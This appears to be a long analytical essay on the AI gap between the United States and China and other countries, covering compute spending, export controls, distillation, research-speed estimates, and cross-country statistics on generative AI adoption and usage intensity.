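Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay examines three ways a lab could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Each can close the gap only if it helps labs with little computing power much more than it helps their rivals.

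A lab could invent better methods. A shortage of compute may push researchers to find efficient ones, and DeepSeek has found several. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and some ideas work better in larger training runs. The richest labs can also pay more. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore thinks invention probably favours the labs with more compute.

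Labs can also imitate the leader's work. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute.

But an imitator that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. American labs can also read Chinese labs' papers. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little need to do if they could copy finished training methods.

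Distillation is the most promising of the three, because it helps the weaker lab more. Epoch AI's evidence for its size is patchy:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, matching their scores without distillation would have taken several times more compute on a test of science questions, and hundreds of times more or beyond on a mathematics test.
- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.
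- OpenAI's small "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. The amount of data isn't the obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

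The size of the student model limits what it can learn. R1 scored 71.5 percent on the science test, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. A lab that distils still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to get strong reasoning on many kinds of task, and it can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself.

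### Have export controls and curbs on distillation worked?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which uses figures for 2025, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies.

Lower spending therefore probably held them back more than higher prices did. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it.

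In July 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) predicted that the capability gap should widen as the controls took hold, but it has not clearly done so. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the capability gap had stayed roughly the same because the compute gap had too. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while China struggles to make enough advanced chips.

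A steady lag doesn't prove that the controls worked or that they failed. China might have caught up without them, but nobody can observe how the same companies would have done with unlimited chips.

Curbs on distillation are newer. In July 2026, Anthropic was still complaining that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). A few days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls, and argues that the two measures together could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. It has a commercial interest in both, because it competes with the companies they would restrict.

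The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the clearest sign of an effect so far, if the unnamed sources are right about its cause. But only one model was late, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in the same month.

### Is the real lead in computing power?

A lead of a few months may be easy to lose, but Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has a more durable advantage in computing power. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and calls this a lead of several years. He concludes that the country can slow its research without giving up its advantage, provided it keeps building data centres and deploying AI.

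The formula Sicherl used for pay can convert this ratio into time. If China's compute doubled every year, it would take ln(9) / ln(2), or 3.2 years, to reach the present American level. If it tripled every year, it would take two years.

Other estimates of the ratio are somewhat lower. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in November 2026, and *Why America Wins* put it at five to one. The basic argument also predates Parrack's analysis. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's real advantage was its total compute, and predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. K2 Thinking's lag showed that they did not.

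Compute doesn't speed up research in proportion, because researchers can run many experiments at once but often need the results of one to plan the next. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. If speed rises with a fixed power of compute, the exponent is

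ln(1.9) / ln(3.5) ≈ 0.5

so research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute. A lab with four times the compute would be about twice as fast.

On these figures, an American lab could match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29 percent of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 percent of its compute left for safety and security.

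The same rule shows how much a cap on research would slow a lab down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from research on more capable models to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research. A 15 percent cap would leave it with just under a quarter of that compute, and so just under half its research speed. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

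The estimate of 1.9 also suggests a value for v. A Chinese lab that relied only on its own research would move at 1/1.9, or 0.53, of the American speed. But the lag has not grown steadily, so Chinese labs must have been moving at close to the American speed. Distillation could account for most of the difference. If it cuts the compute needed to a third, it raises research speed by a factor of about 1.7, which brings 0.53 up to 0.9. More efficient research in China or ideas published by American labs could also explain the difference. A v of 0.5 for a China without American help is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on one rough guess about how compute affects research.

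Parrack's argument depends on that low value. If copying kept China at v = 1, an American lab that cut its research compute to 29 percent would progress at 0.53 times its normal speed and lose a seven-month lead in about 15 months. Parrack accepts that the lead is an illusion if China can take it by distillation or theft. He sees this as another reason for pacing, because American labs need time to improve their security.

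He also considers three ways the compute advantage could fail to protect the United States. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. The AI Futures Project noted that Google had only about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, while DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. It thought China could catch up, or even take the lead, by concentrating its chips better.

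Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. This is true only of very large labs. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a lab with a third of American compute would need a sixth of its own to match half of China's, and a lab with a ninth would need half of its own.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. If Chinese companies could buy compute without the 60 percent markup, the same money would buy 1.6 times as much. The typical American lab would then have 2.2 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart instead of 3.5 times, and its research would be about 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.9. The American lab would still lead, but Chinese companies would probably spend more if they could buy better chips. The future of the controls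 is uncertain, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts an outcome between bargaining over them with China and enforcing them strictly.

The remaining danger is that the United States might slow down too much and accidentally let China pull ahead. Based on Parrack's figures, a small mistake would probably be reversible. If American labs fell two months behind and returned to 1.9 times the speed of Chinese labs, they would catch up in a little over two months. But that speed assumes both countries have equally capable models. Labs increasingly use their best models to do research, so if China were ahead, it would have better AI researchers as well as better products, and the longer the United States took to notice, the harder it would be to catch up.

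## How many people and firms use AI in each country?

The United States has the most capable models and the most computing power, but 20 countries have a larger share of people who use AI. Microsoft estimates that 33.0 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the United States used a generative AI product, such as ChatGPT, between April and June 2026, compared with 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates.

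The table shows how Microsoft's estimates have changed since early 2025. The 2025 figures are from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 are from two news reports on the latest edition, one in the Emirati newspaper البيان (*الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, 2026) and one on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

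| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
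| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States fell from 23rd to 24th place during 2025, then rose to 21st in early 2026 and stayed there. Microsoft credits the United Arab Emirates' lead partly to an early start. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. About 67 percent of its residents say they trust AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. But trust may also grow as people use AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether trust or use came first.

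### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft can't see what everyone in a country does online. It starts with data from Windows computers and scales them up. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

share using AI = share of Windows users who use AI × computer factor × mobile factor

Microsoft estimates the share of Windows users who use AI from visits to 19 AI sites and apps. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of tracked activity a month, but that total includes activity unrelated to AI, so someone who spends a minute a month on ChatGPT can still count as an AI user.

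The computer factor scores countries on computers per working-age person, from 0.1 for the country with the fewest to 1 for a country at the 90th percentile. It is a relative score, not the share of people who have a computer. The mobile factor is based on how much web traffic comes from phones compared with computers.

Suppose that 40 percent of a country's Windows users use AI and the country's computer factor is 0.5. Microsoft would estimate that 20 percent of people use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, it would estimate that 30 percent use AI on a phone. Microsoft assumes that using AI on one device makes a person no more likely to use it on the other, so 20 percent of 30 percent, or 6 percent, use it on both. The total share of people who use AI is 20 + 30 − 6 = 44 percent.

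People who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than others to use it on a phone. If all of them did, the total in this example would be only 30 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption could make the estimates slightly too high.

Many Windows users also refuse to share their data, especially in parts of Europe. Where the sharing rate is below average, Microsoft blends the country's figure for AI use with the world figure. If the sharing rate is half the average, the two figures get equal weight, so a country at 40 percent would drop to 30 percent if the world figure were 20 percent. This keeps small samples from producing extreme results, but it also understates how much unusual countries differ from the rest of the world.

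In Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), countries with too little data get the average for their region. Nigeria, Niger and ten other West African countries all have 9.3 percent for the end of 2025. Nigeria's income per head is about two and a half times Niger's, so their real shares probably differ, but a lag calculated from these estimates would be zero because both countries were given the same average.

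The figures also leave out AI built into other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). An office worker who uses AI only through the assistant in a word processor isn't counted as a user.

### Why China's figure is so uncertain

Microsoft put China at 16.3 percent at the end of 2025, level with the world average. That is probably much too low. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft's data on China are incomplete. Their list of AI sites includes DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, a very popular chatbot from ByteDance, which created TikTok.

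Misra and colleagues' own figures for China also differ. Their country table has 15.4 percent for the first half of 2025, but they write in the text that China's share rose from 8 to 20 percent after DeepSeek's success in January. This could be because the table averages data going back to late 2024, before most of that rise. The estimate for the second half of 2025 is harder to explain, because it is still below 20 percent even though they thought the growth had lasted.

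China's official internet agency, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. Misra and colleagues estimated about 195 million, less than half as many. Both found that use more than doubled in the first half of the year.

American surveys also find far more users than Microsoft does. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who began surveying Americans for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that about 55 percent of those aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. Microsoft estimated 28.3 percent for the second half of that year.

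Microsoft estimates that in the first half of 2025 the share of people using AI was 1.7 times as high in the United States as in China. In the two surveys it was 1.5 times as high, although CNNIC's percentage includes children and old people. Comparing CNNIC's figure for China with Microsoft's for the United States would make China appear to be well ahead.

### Is the gap between rich and poor regions growing?

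Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The percentage-point gap in AI use between them has grown in every edition of its report.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
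| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North. This is true in percentage points, but the North started from a higher level. Over the whole period, the number of users per person grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South, so the gap widened in percentage points but the ratio between the regions barely changed.

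The South is more than a year behind the North in AI use. The North was already at 22.9 percent in the first half of 2025, compared with 16.2 percent in the South now. The exact lag depends on how fast use grew in the North before Microsoft's records begin.

### How many years behind the Emirates is the United States?

The same problem affects any comparison with the United Arab Emirates, which had passed the current US level of adoption before the first estimate. One can try to estimate adoption in the missing years by assuming a shape for the adoption curve.

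Because shares can't pass 100 percent, a common choice is to measure their growth in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who use the technology. If the log-odds rise at a steady rate, the share follows an S-curve that levels off at 100 percent.

The Emirates' rise from 59.4 to 64.0 percent in half a year increased the log-odds from 0.381 to 0.575, a gain of 0.195, or 0.39 a year. The United States was at 28.3 percent at the end of 2025, which gives log-odds of −0.930. The difference between the two countries was therefore 1.505, and dividing by 0.39 gives a lag of about 3.9 years.

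A lag of 3.9 years can't be right, because it would mean that more than a quarter of working-age people in the Emirates used generative AI in early 2022, when hardly anyone anywhere did. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, only 3.1 years before the end of 2025. AI use in the Emirates must have grown faster in the years before the data begin than in late 2025.

Newer data give a shorter lag. The Emirates' share rose from 59.4 to 73.3 percent in about a year, a gain of 0.63 in log-odds. In the second quarter of 2026, the difference from the United States was 1.72 in log-odds, or 2.7 years at that rate.

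| | End of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in log-odds | 1.50 | 1.72 |
| Emirates' assumed past speed, per year | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Estimated American lag | 3.9 years | 2.7 years |

Over those few months, the United States fell further behind the Emirates in log-odds, yet its estimated lag shrank by more than a year. The lag shrank only because the calculation projects the Emirates' recent growth backwards, and that growth had sped up.

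The records show that the Emirates were at 59.4 percent in the first half of 2025, so the United States was at least about a year behind in the second quarter of 2026. The lag can't have been much more than three and a half years, because ChatGPT was no older than that. The true lag could be anywhere in between, and 2.7 years is only a guess within that range.

A short record can be enough to measure the gap between countries that are closer together. South Korea's share rose from 30.7 percent in the second half of 2025 to 37.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, passing the current American share of 33.0 percent. A straight line between the two South Korean estimates puts the United States five or six months behind, depending on whether each estimate stands for the middle or the end of its period. A year earlier the United States had been slightly ahead. Microsoft also estimated in late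 2025 that South Korea's best model was 5.9 months behind the American frontier, so South Korea has recently been about half a year behind the United States in building AI and about half a year ahead in using it.

### Counting firms

Surveys of firms are even more sensitive to definitions. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. For most of 2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and in the autumn about 10 percent said yes. Late in the year it began to ask about AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share rose to about 17 percent. Hardly any of that increase can reflect a real change in AI use, because it happened within a few weeks.

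Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20.0 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The Census Bureau's survey also covers smaller firms, which tend to use AI less. Eurostat asks about a list of technologies, some of which, such as image recognition, are much older than ChatGPT.

The newer American question removes most of the large lead that EU firms appear to have when Eurostat's 20 percent is compared with the older American figure. The EU's share rose by 6.5 points in a year, so at that rate the change in the question moves the American figure by about as much as a year of diffusion would.

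The consulting firm McKinsey reported a much higher figure in 2025. In its global survey, which Misra and colleagues cite, 78 percent of companies used AI in at least one business function. Official surveys are designed to represent all firms, most of which are small, whereas business surveys like McKinsey's usually reach more large companies. Large companies are also more likely to have at least one department that uses AI, because they have more departments.

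A count of firms, like a count of people, ignores how much each one uses AI. It also gives a bakery the same weight as a bank. If large firms adopt AI first, the share of workers in firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. Two countries where firms of the same size adopt AI at the same rate could then have different shares of firms using AI just because one has more small businesses.

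China has set targets for adoption as well as for research. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The plan calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

The plan doesn't make clear whether its targets are percentages of people, firms or devices. If they are percentages of people, China was about halfway to the 2027 target in June 2025 by CNNIC's count, but less than a quarter of the way by Microsoft's. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China may already have been much closer. The targets show that the government cares about diffusion, but they are too vague to compare with any other country's figures.

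### Faster than computers and the internet

AI has spread faster than earlier digital technologies. Microsoft says more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools within three years. Bick, Blandin and Deming offer a better comparison because they counted users in one country and used similar survey questions for each technology.

| Technology in the United States | Counted from | Share of adults using it about three years later |
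|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 1981, the IBM PC | 20% |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commercial traffic | 30% |
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 55% |

Language models could write passable text before ChatGPT, and people could buy personal computers before the IBM PC. Both starting dates are therefore late, which favours AI somewhat less than if only its own date were late. If the count for computers started in 1973, as in the studies of adoption lags, they would have taken eleven years to reach 20 percent.

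Price partly explains why generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars in the early 1980s, while ChatGPT had a free version at launch. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer. Its faster spread overall came from use outside work, where people can try a free website without an employer's permission or new equipment.

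Electricity took decades to reach most countries, but a company can launch a chatbot in a hundred countries on the same day because people use it over their existing internet connections. Microsoft's lowest estimate of AI use in any country at the end of 2025 was 5.1 percent, in Cambodia.

Even that figure needs some caution, because the computer factor in Microsoft's method can't fall below 0.1, so the result can be close to zero only if hardly any Windows users in the country use AI. Still, it would be surprising if there were a country where nobody used it. For AI, the diffusion lag has almost entirely replaced the adoption lag as a way of telling countries apart.

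### What still keeps people from using AI

AI could spread quickly only where the networks it relies on already existed. According to Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI. The table shows how many people in each region had each of these basics, and how many used AI in early 2026.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
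| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Electricity is now a smaller obstacle to AI use in the South than the internet. About 11 percent of people there have no electricity, and another 23 percent have electricity but don't use the internet.

Misra and colleagues argue that lack of access, rather than lack of interest, is the main barrier to AI use in poorly connected countries. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet use among those with enough data, an average of 9 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 17 percent in the full set of 111 countries. Among people with internet access, however, the average was 23 percent in these 15 countries and 20 percent in the others. It was 34 percent in Zambia and 33 percent in Pakistan.

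This is encouraging, but people in Zambia who aren't yet online may not use AI at the same rate once connected. People already online in a poor country are likely to be richer and better educated than those who aren't, and Misra and colleagues accept that later users may take up AI more slowly. The figures are also fragile. The paper's full table lists 55 percent of internet users in Burundi, which isn't among the 15, as using AI, but that number comes from dividing an average for all of East Africa by Burundi's very small share of people online.

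For the South as a whole, internet access explains roughly half of the gap. Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South. If the South had the same share of people online as the North and 23 percent of them still used AI, its AI adoption rate would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent, closing a little under half of the 12-point gap.

Language is one possible explanation. Early chatbots worked much better in English than in most other languages. On a set of questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, the model behind the first ChatGPT scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of people in South Korea who use AI rose from 25.9 to 40.6 percent in a year, the largest percentage-point gain in the first table.

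Microsoft attributes the rise in South Korea partly to models' better Korean, along with government policy and a craze in April 2025 for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. All three happened within a few months of each other, so their effects can't be separated. But Japan's experience also suggests that people use AI more when it improves in their language. On one general knowledge test, OpenAI's models went from scoring 20 points lower in Japanese than in English to 9 points lower, and on a harder test GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese. The share of people in Japan who use AI grew by almost half in a year, though it is still below the American share.

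Restrictions on access can matter more than any of these factors. American companies don't offer their chatbots in China, and sanctions or government controls limit them in several other countries. DeepSeek's chatbot was free and available in those places, and people adopted it quickly. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's share of AI use at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. The Chinese figure is doubtful because Microsoft's published list leaves out the Chinese chatbot Doubao. DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe, where people already had good alternatives.

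Price seems to have mattered in Africa, where Microsoft estimates that people use DeepSeek two to four times as much as in other regions. The chatbot requires no subscription and no credit card, which many Africans don't have. Chinese companies such as Huawei also promoted it there through deals with local phone companies, so price wasn't the only reason for its popularity.

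## How much more do some countries use AI per person?

The share of people who use AI does not show how much each of them uses it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, which uses its own Claude models heavily, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The amount also varies widely between firms. Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) reports that more than 9,000 organisations were processing over 10 billion tokens with OpenAI's models, and nearly 200 over a trillion. If a short chatbot exchange takes 1,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would cover a billion exchanges.

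AI use per person is the share of people who use AI multiplied by the average use per user. For example, if half the people in a rich country used AI for 10 hours a month, use per person would be 5 hours. If a tenth of the people in a poor country used it for 30 hours a month, use per person would be only 3 hours, even though each user there used AI three times as much.

AI use has no agreed unit. Messages and conversations are easy to count, but counting them gives a request for a recipe the same weight as a request for a working app. Tokens more closely reflect the amount of computing involved. Paid subscriptions show that people value a product, though $20 a month is much harder to afford in some countries than in others. AI companies also measure how often people use advanced features, such as data analysis, and how many decisions they leave to the AI.

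### Which countries use Claude most?

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares countries by use per head of the working-age population. Anthropic (2026) calculates each country's score as

usage index = share of the world's Claude use / share of the world's working-age population

A score of 1 is average. Denmark's 2.1 means people there use Claude about twice as much as expected for its population. Anthropic locates each conversation by its internet address. The country scores come from Claude's consumer app, so they leave out use by firms that build Claude into their own software.

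The table gives scores for some of the heaviest and lightest users in November 2025, from Rozumny, in *Claude AI Usage by Country*.

| Country | Usage index |
|---|---|
| Israel | 4.90 |
| Singapore | 4.19 |
| United States | 3.69 |
| Australia | 3.27 |
| Switzerland | 3.21 |
| Canada | 3.15 |
| South Korea | 3.12 |
| Mozambique | 0.13 |
| Madagascar | 0.07 |
| Tanzania | 0.03 |

Israelis used Claude about 160 times as much per person as Tanzanians. The gap in overall AI use is probably smaller, because DeepSeek is unusually popular in Africa and Anthropic's data doesn't include its users.

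*How Australia Uses Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Singapore ranked first in Claude use per person, followed by Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Australia, which scored 4.1. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia came first in the latest edition, from June, with a score above 6.

A country's use per person can rarely rise by half in a few months relative to the rest of the world. Anthropic changed how it samples conversations for the June edition, which may account for some of the increase. The company was also opening an office in Sydney that spring, so Claude may have gained Australian customers from other chatbots.

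The same problem affects the American score. The United States was fifth in Claude use per head in February but only 21st in Microsoft's ranking of countries by the share of people who use AI. Americans who use AI may use it more than users elsewhere do, or they may be more likely to choose Claude. It isn't possible to tell which from Anthropic's data.

### Heavy users in light-use countries

Claude use rises with income, but less than proportionally. A country with 1 percent higher GDP per person uses Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person, but only half as much per dollar of income. Anthropic warns that income may not be the cause, because richer countries also differ in education and many other ways.

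Differences in AI use between US states depend more on the kind of work people do than on income. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences. Australia has a similar pattern. Western Australia, a mining state, has the country's highest income per head but uses Claude less than expected for its population.

Anthropic reports in a brief on India that the country had 5.8 percent of the world's Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per person. The table compares India with Australia, where use per person is much higher.

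| | India, November 2025 | World, November 2025 | Australia, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 51% | 46% | 46% |
| Coursework | 21% | 19% | 7% |
| Personal use | 28% | 35% | 47% |
| Time the average task would take without AI | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Decisions left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

These figures come from different months, and coursework's share of worldwide use fell to 12 percent by February, partly because of school holidays. But other countries follow the same pattern. Where people use Claude less per person, the average task tends to be longer and users leave more of the decisions to Claude.

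This is probably because the few people who use Claude in a poor country are not typical of its population. Many are programmers. In India, 45 percent of Claude tasks involve software, the highest share of any country. As AI spreads, more people start using it for things like recipes and sports scores, so the average task gets easier even if programmers do as much as before and total use per person rises.

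### Are countries converging?

Use of Claude has become slightly less equal across countries. The top 20 countries' share of the sum of all countries' per-person use rose from 45 percent in August 2025 to 48 percent in February 2026 (Anthropic 2026, March edition). Because the gap is growing, we can't project a convergence date from this trend.

Anthropic has estimated a date only for American states, where the gaps are shrinking. Its model assumes that a state's score moves towards 1 every three months:

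new score = old score^β

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the faster the states converge. With β at 0.77, a state with a score of 2 would fall to 1.7 after three months and to about 1.3 after a year. At 0.99, which is close to the pace of important technologies in the twentieth century, half of the gap (in logarithms) would remain after 17 years.

Anthropic's simplest estimate of β for August to November 2025 was 0.77, which would close 90 percent of the gap in a little over two years. But random errors in the scores make convergence look faster than it is. A state whose score was too high by chance in August would probably score lower in November, even if its people used Claude as much as before. Anthropic corrected for this by predicting each state's August score from the jobs its people do. This gave a β of 0.86 to 0.89, which implies four to five years, so Anthropic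 reported a range of two to five years.

Three months later, new data changed the range to five to nine years. An estimate that can double in three months is too unstable to plan around. There is also no reason to apply it to countries, whose incomes differ far more than those of American states.

ChatGPT data from later in 2026 are more encouraging. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that, in the second quarter, messages per person rose faster in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa than elsewhere. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most in its ranking of 144 countries. But changes in rank don't show how much the gap narrowed, because a small change in use can move a country many places when others have nearly the same level of use.

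### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) is about how much people use AI's more advanced abilities. A capability overhang is the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. OpenAI measures it mainly by reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it works through a problem before answering. Harder questions usually need more of these tokens.

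To compare customers on the same plan, OpenAI looked at subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. The heaviest 5 percent of users used at least seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones.

The gaps depend on the task. Singapore, the leader in coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages per user as a typical country. The leading countries sent only 46 percent more messages per user for finding information and making creative media. They used advanced tools, such as data analysis and the programming agent Codex, two to four times as much as the median country.

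Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most reasoning tokens per subscriber. *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap* reports that a later OpenAI study put India in the top five. OpenAI acknowledges that where $20 is a large part of a monthly income, mostly people with demanding work will pay for ChatGPT Plus, so these results don't mean that the average Pakistani uses more advanced AI than the average Singaporean. This is also why India can rank near the top in ChatGPT use per subscriber even though it is near the bottom in Claude use per person.

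The Indian study also found that people in the leading cities used data analysis up to 30 times as much as those in the lagging regions, and Codex nine times as much. National averages hide these differences within a country. They would also hide it if a few firms ran agents all day and nobody else used AI.

Heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats people who use more AI reasoning as more productive, and that OpenAI would gain most from heavier use. The objection is fair. OpenAI cites a survey in which workers who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but those workers may have had jobs better suited to AI. High reasoning-token use can reflect a hard problem, or a simple one for which the model generated more reasoning than necessary.

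### Counting tokens

China's government publishes national token totals. Its National Data Administration said daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025. That is a 300-fold increase in 18 months, to about 21,000 tokens a day per person.

There is no comparable figure for the United States. Google said in July 2025 that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 32 trillion a day, roughly as many as all of China. Dividing Google's total by the American population would not give American use per head, because the total includes users around the world and leaves out Americans' use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

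The amount of work each token represents also varies. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median one, while a typical explanation uses a fifth as many. Token use only roughly tracks the value of the work. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Part of China's 300-fold increase probably came from reasoning models and agents, which produce far more text than early chatbots did for the same request.

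Counting messages has the opposite problem, because people send fewer when they delegate more. A typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds in Claude's ordinary app but one prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If everyone switched to agents, messages per person could fall while AI did more work. OpenAI's figures for messages per person also leave out Codex and its products for companies and schools, so OpenAI (2026) says they understate use at work.

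Location causes further errors. Both companies' rankings leave out countries where they don't operate, including China. Anthropic also excludes traffic that it recognises as coming from virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is. Someone in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a VPN therefore isn't counted, or is counted in another country if Anthropic doesn't recognise the VPN. Unrecognised VPN traffic could noticeably raise the score of a small country with many servers, such as Singapore. Anthropic dropped the Seychelles from its rankings because so much of the traffic from there was abusive.

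### Turning the gap into years

Calculating a usage lag requires a record of the leader's past use per person, in the same unit as the follower's present use. Anthropic's index doesn't provide this because it is based on each country's share of total Claude use. If everyone used Claude twice as much, every country's score would stay the same.

The published figures give only a wide range for how long India lags behind Singapore in Claude use per person. In August 2025, Singapore's score was 4.6 and India's was 0.27, according to Anthropic, so Singaporeans used Claude 17 times as much per person. If Singapore's use had been doubling every three months, it would have matched India's August 2025 level about a year earlier. If it had been doubling every six months, the lag would be two years. Doubling once a year would give a lag of more than four years, which is impossible because Anthropic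 had released its first Claude model only 29 months before.

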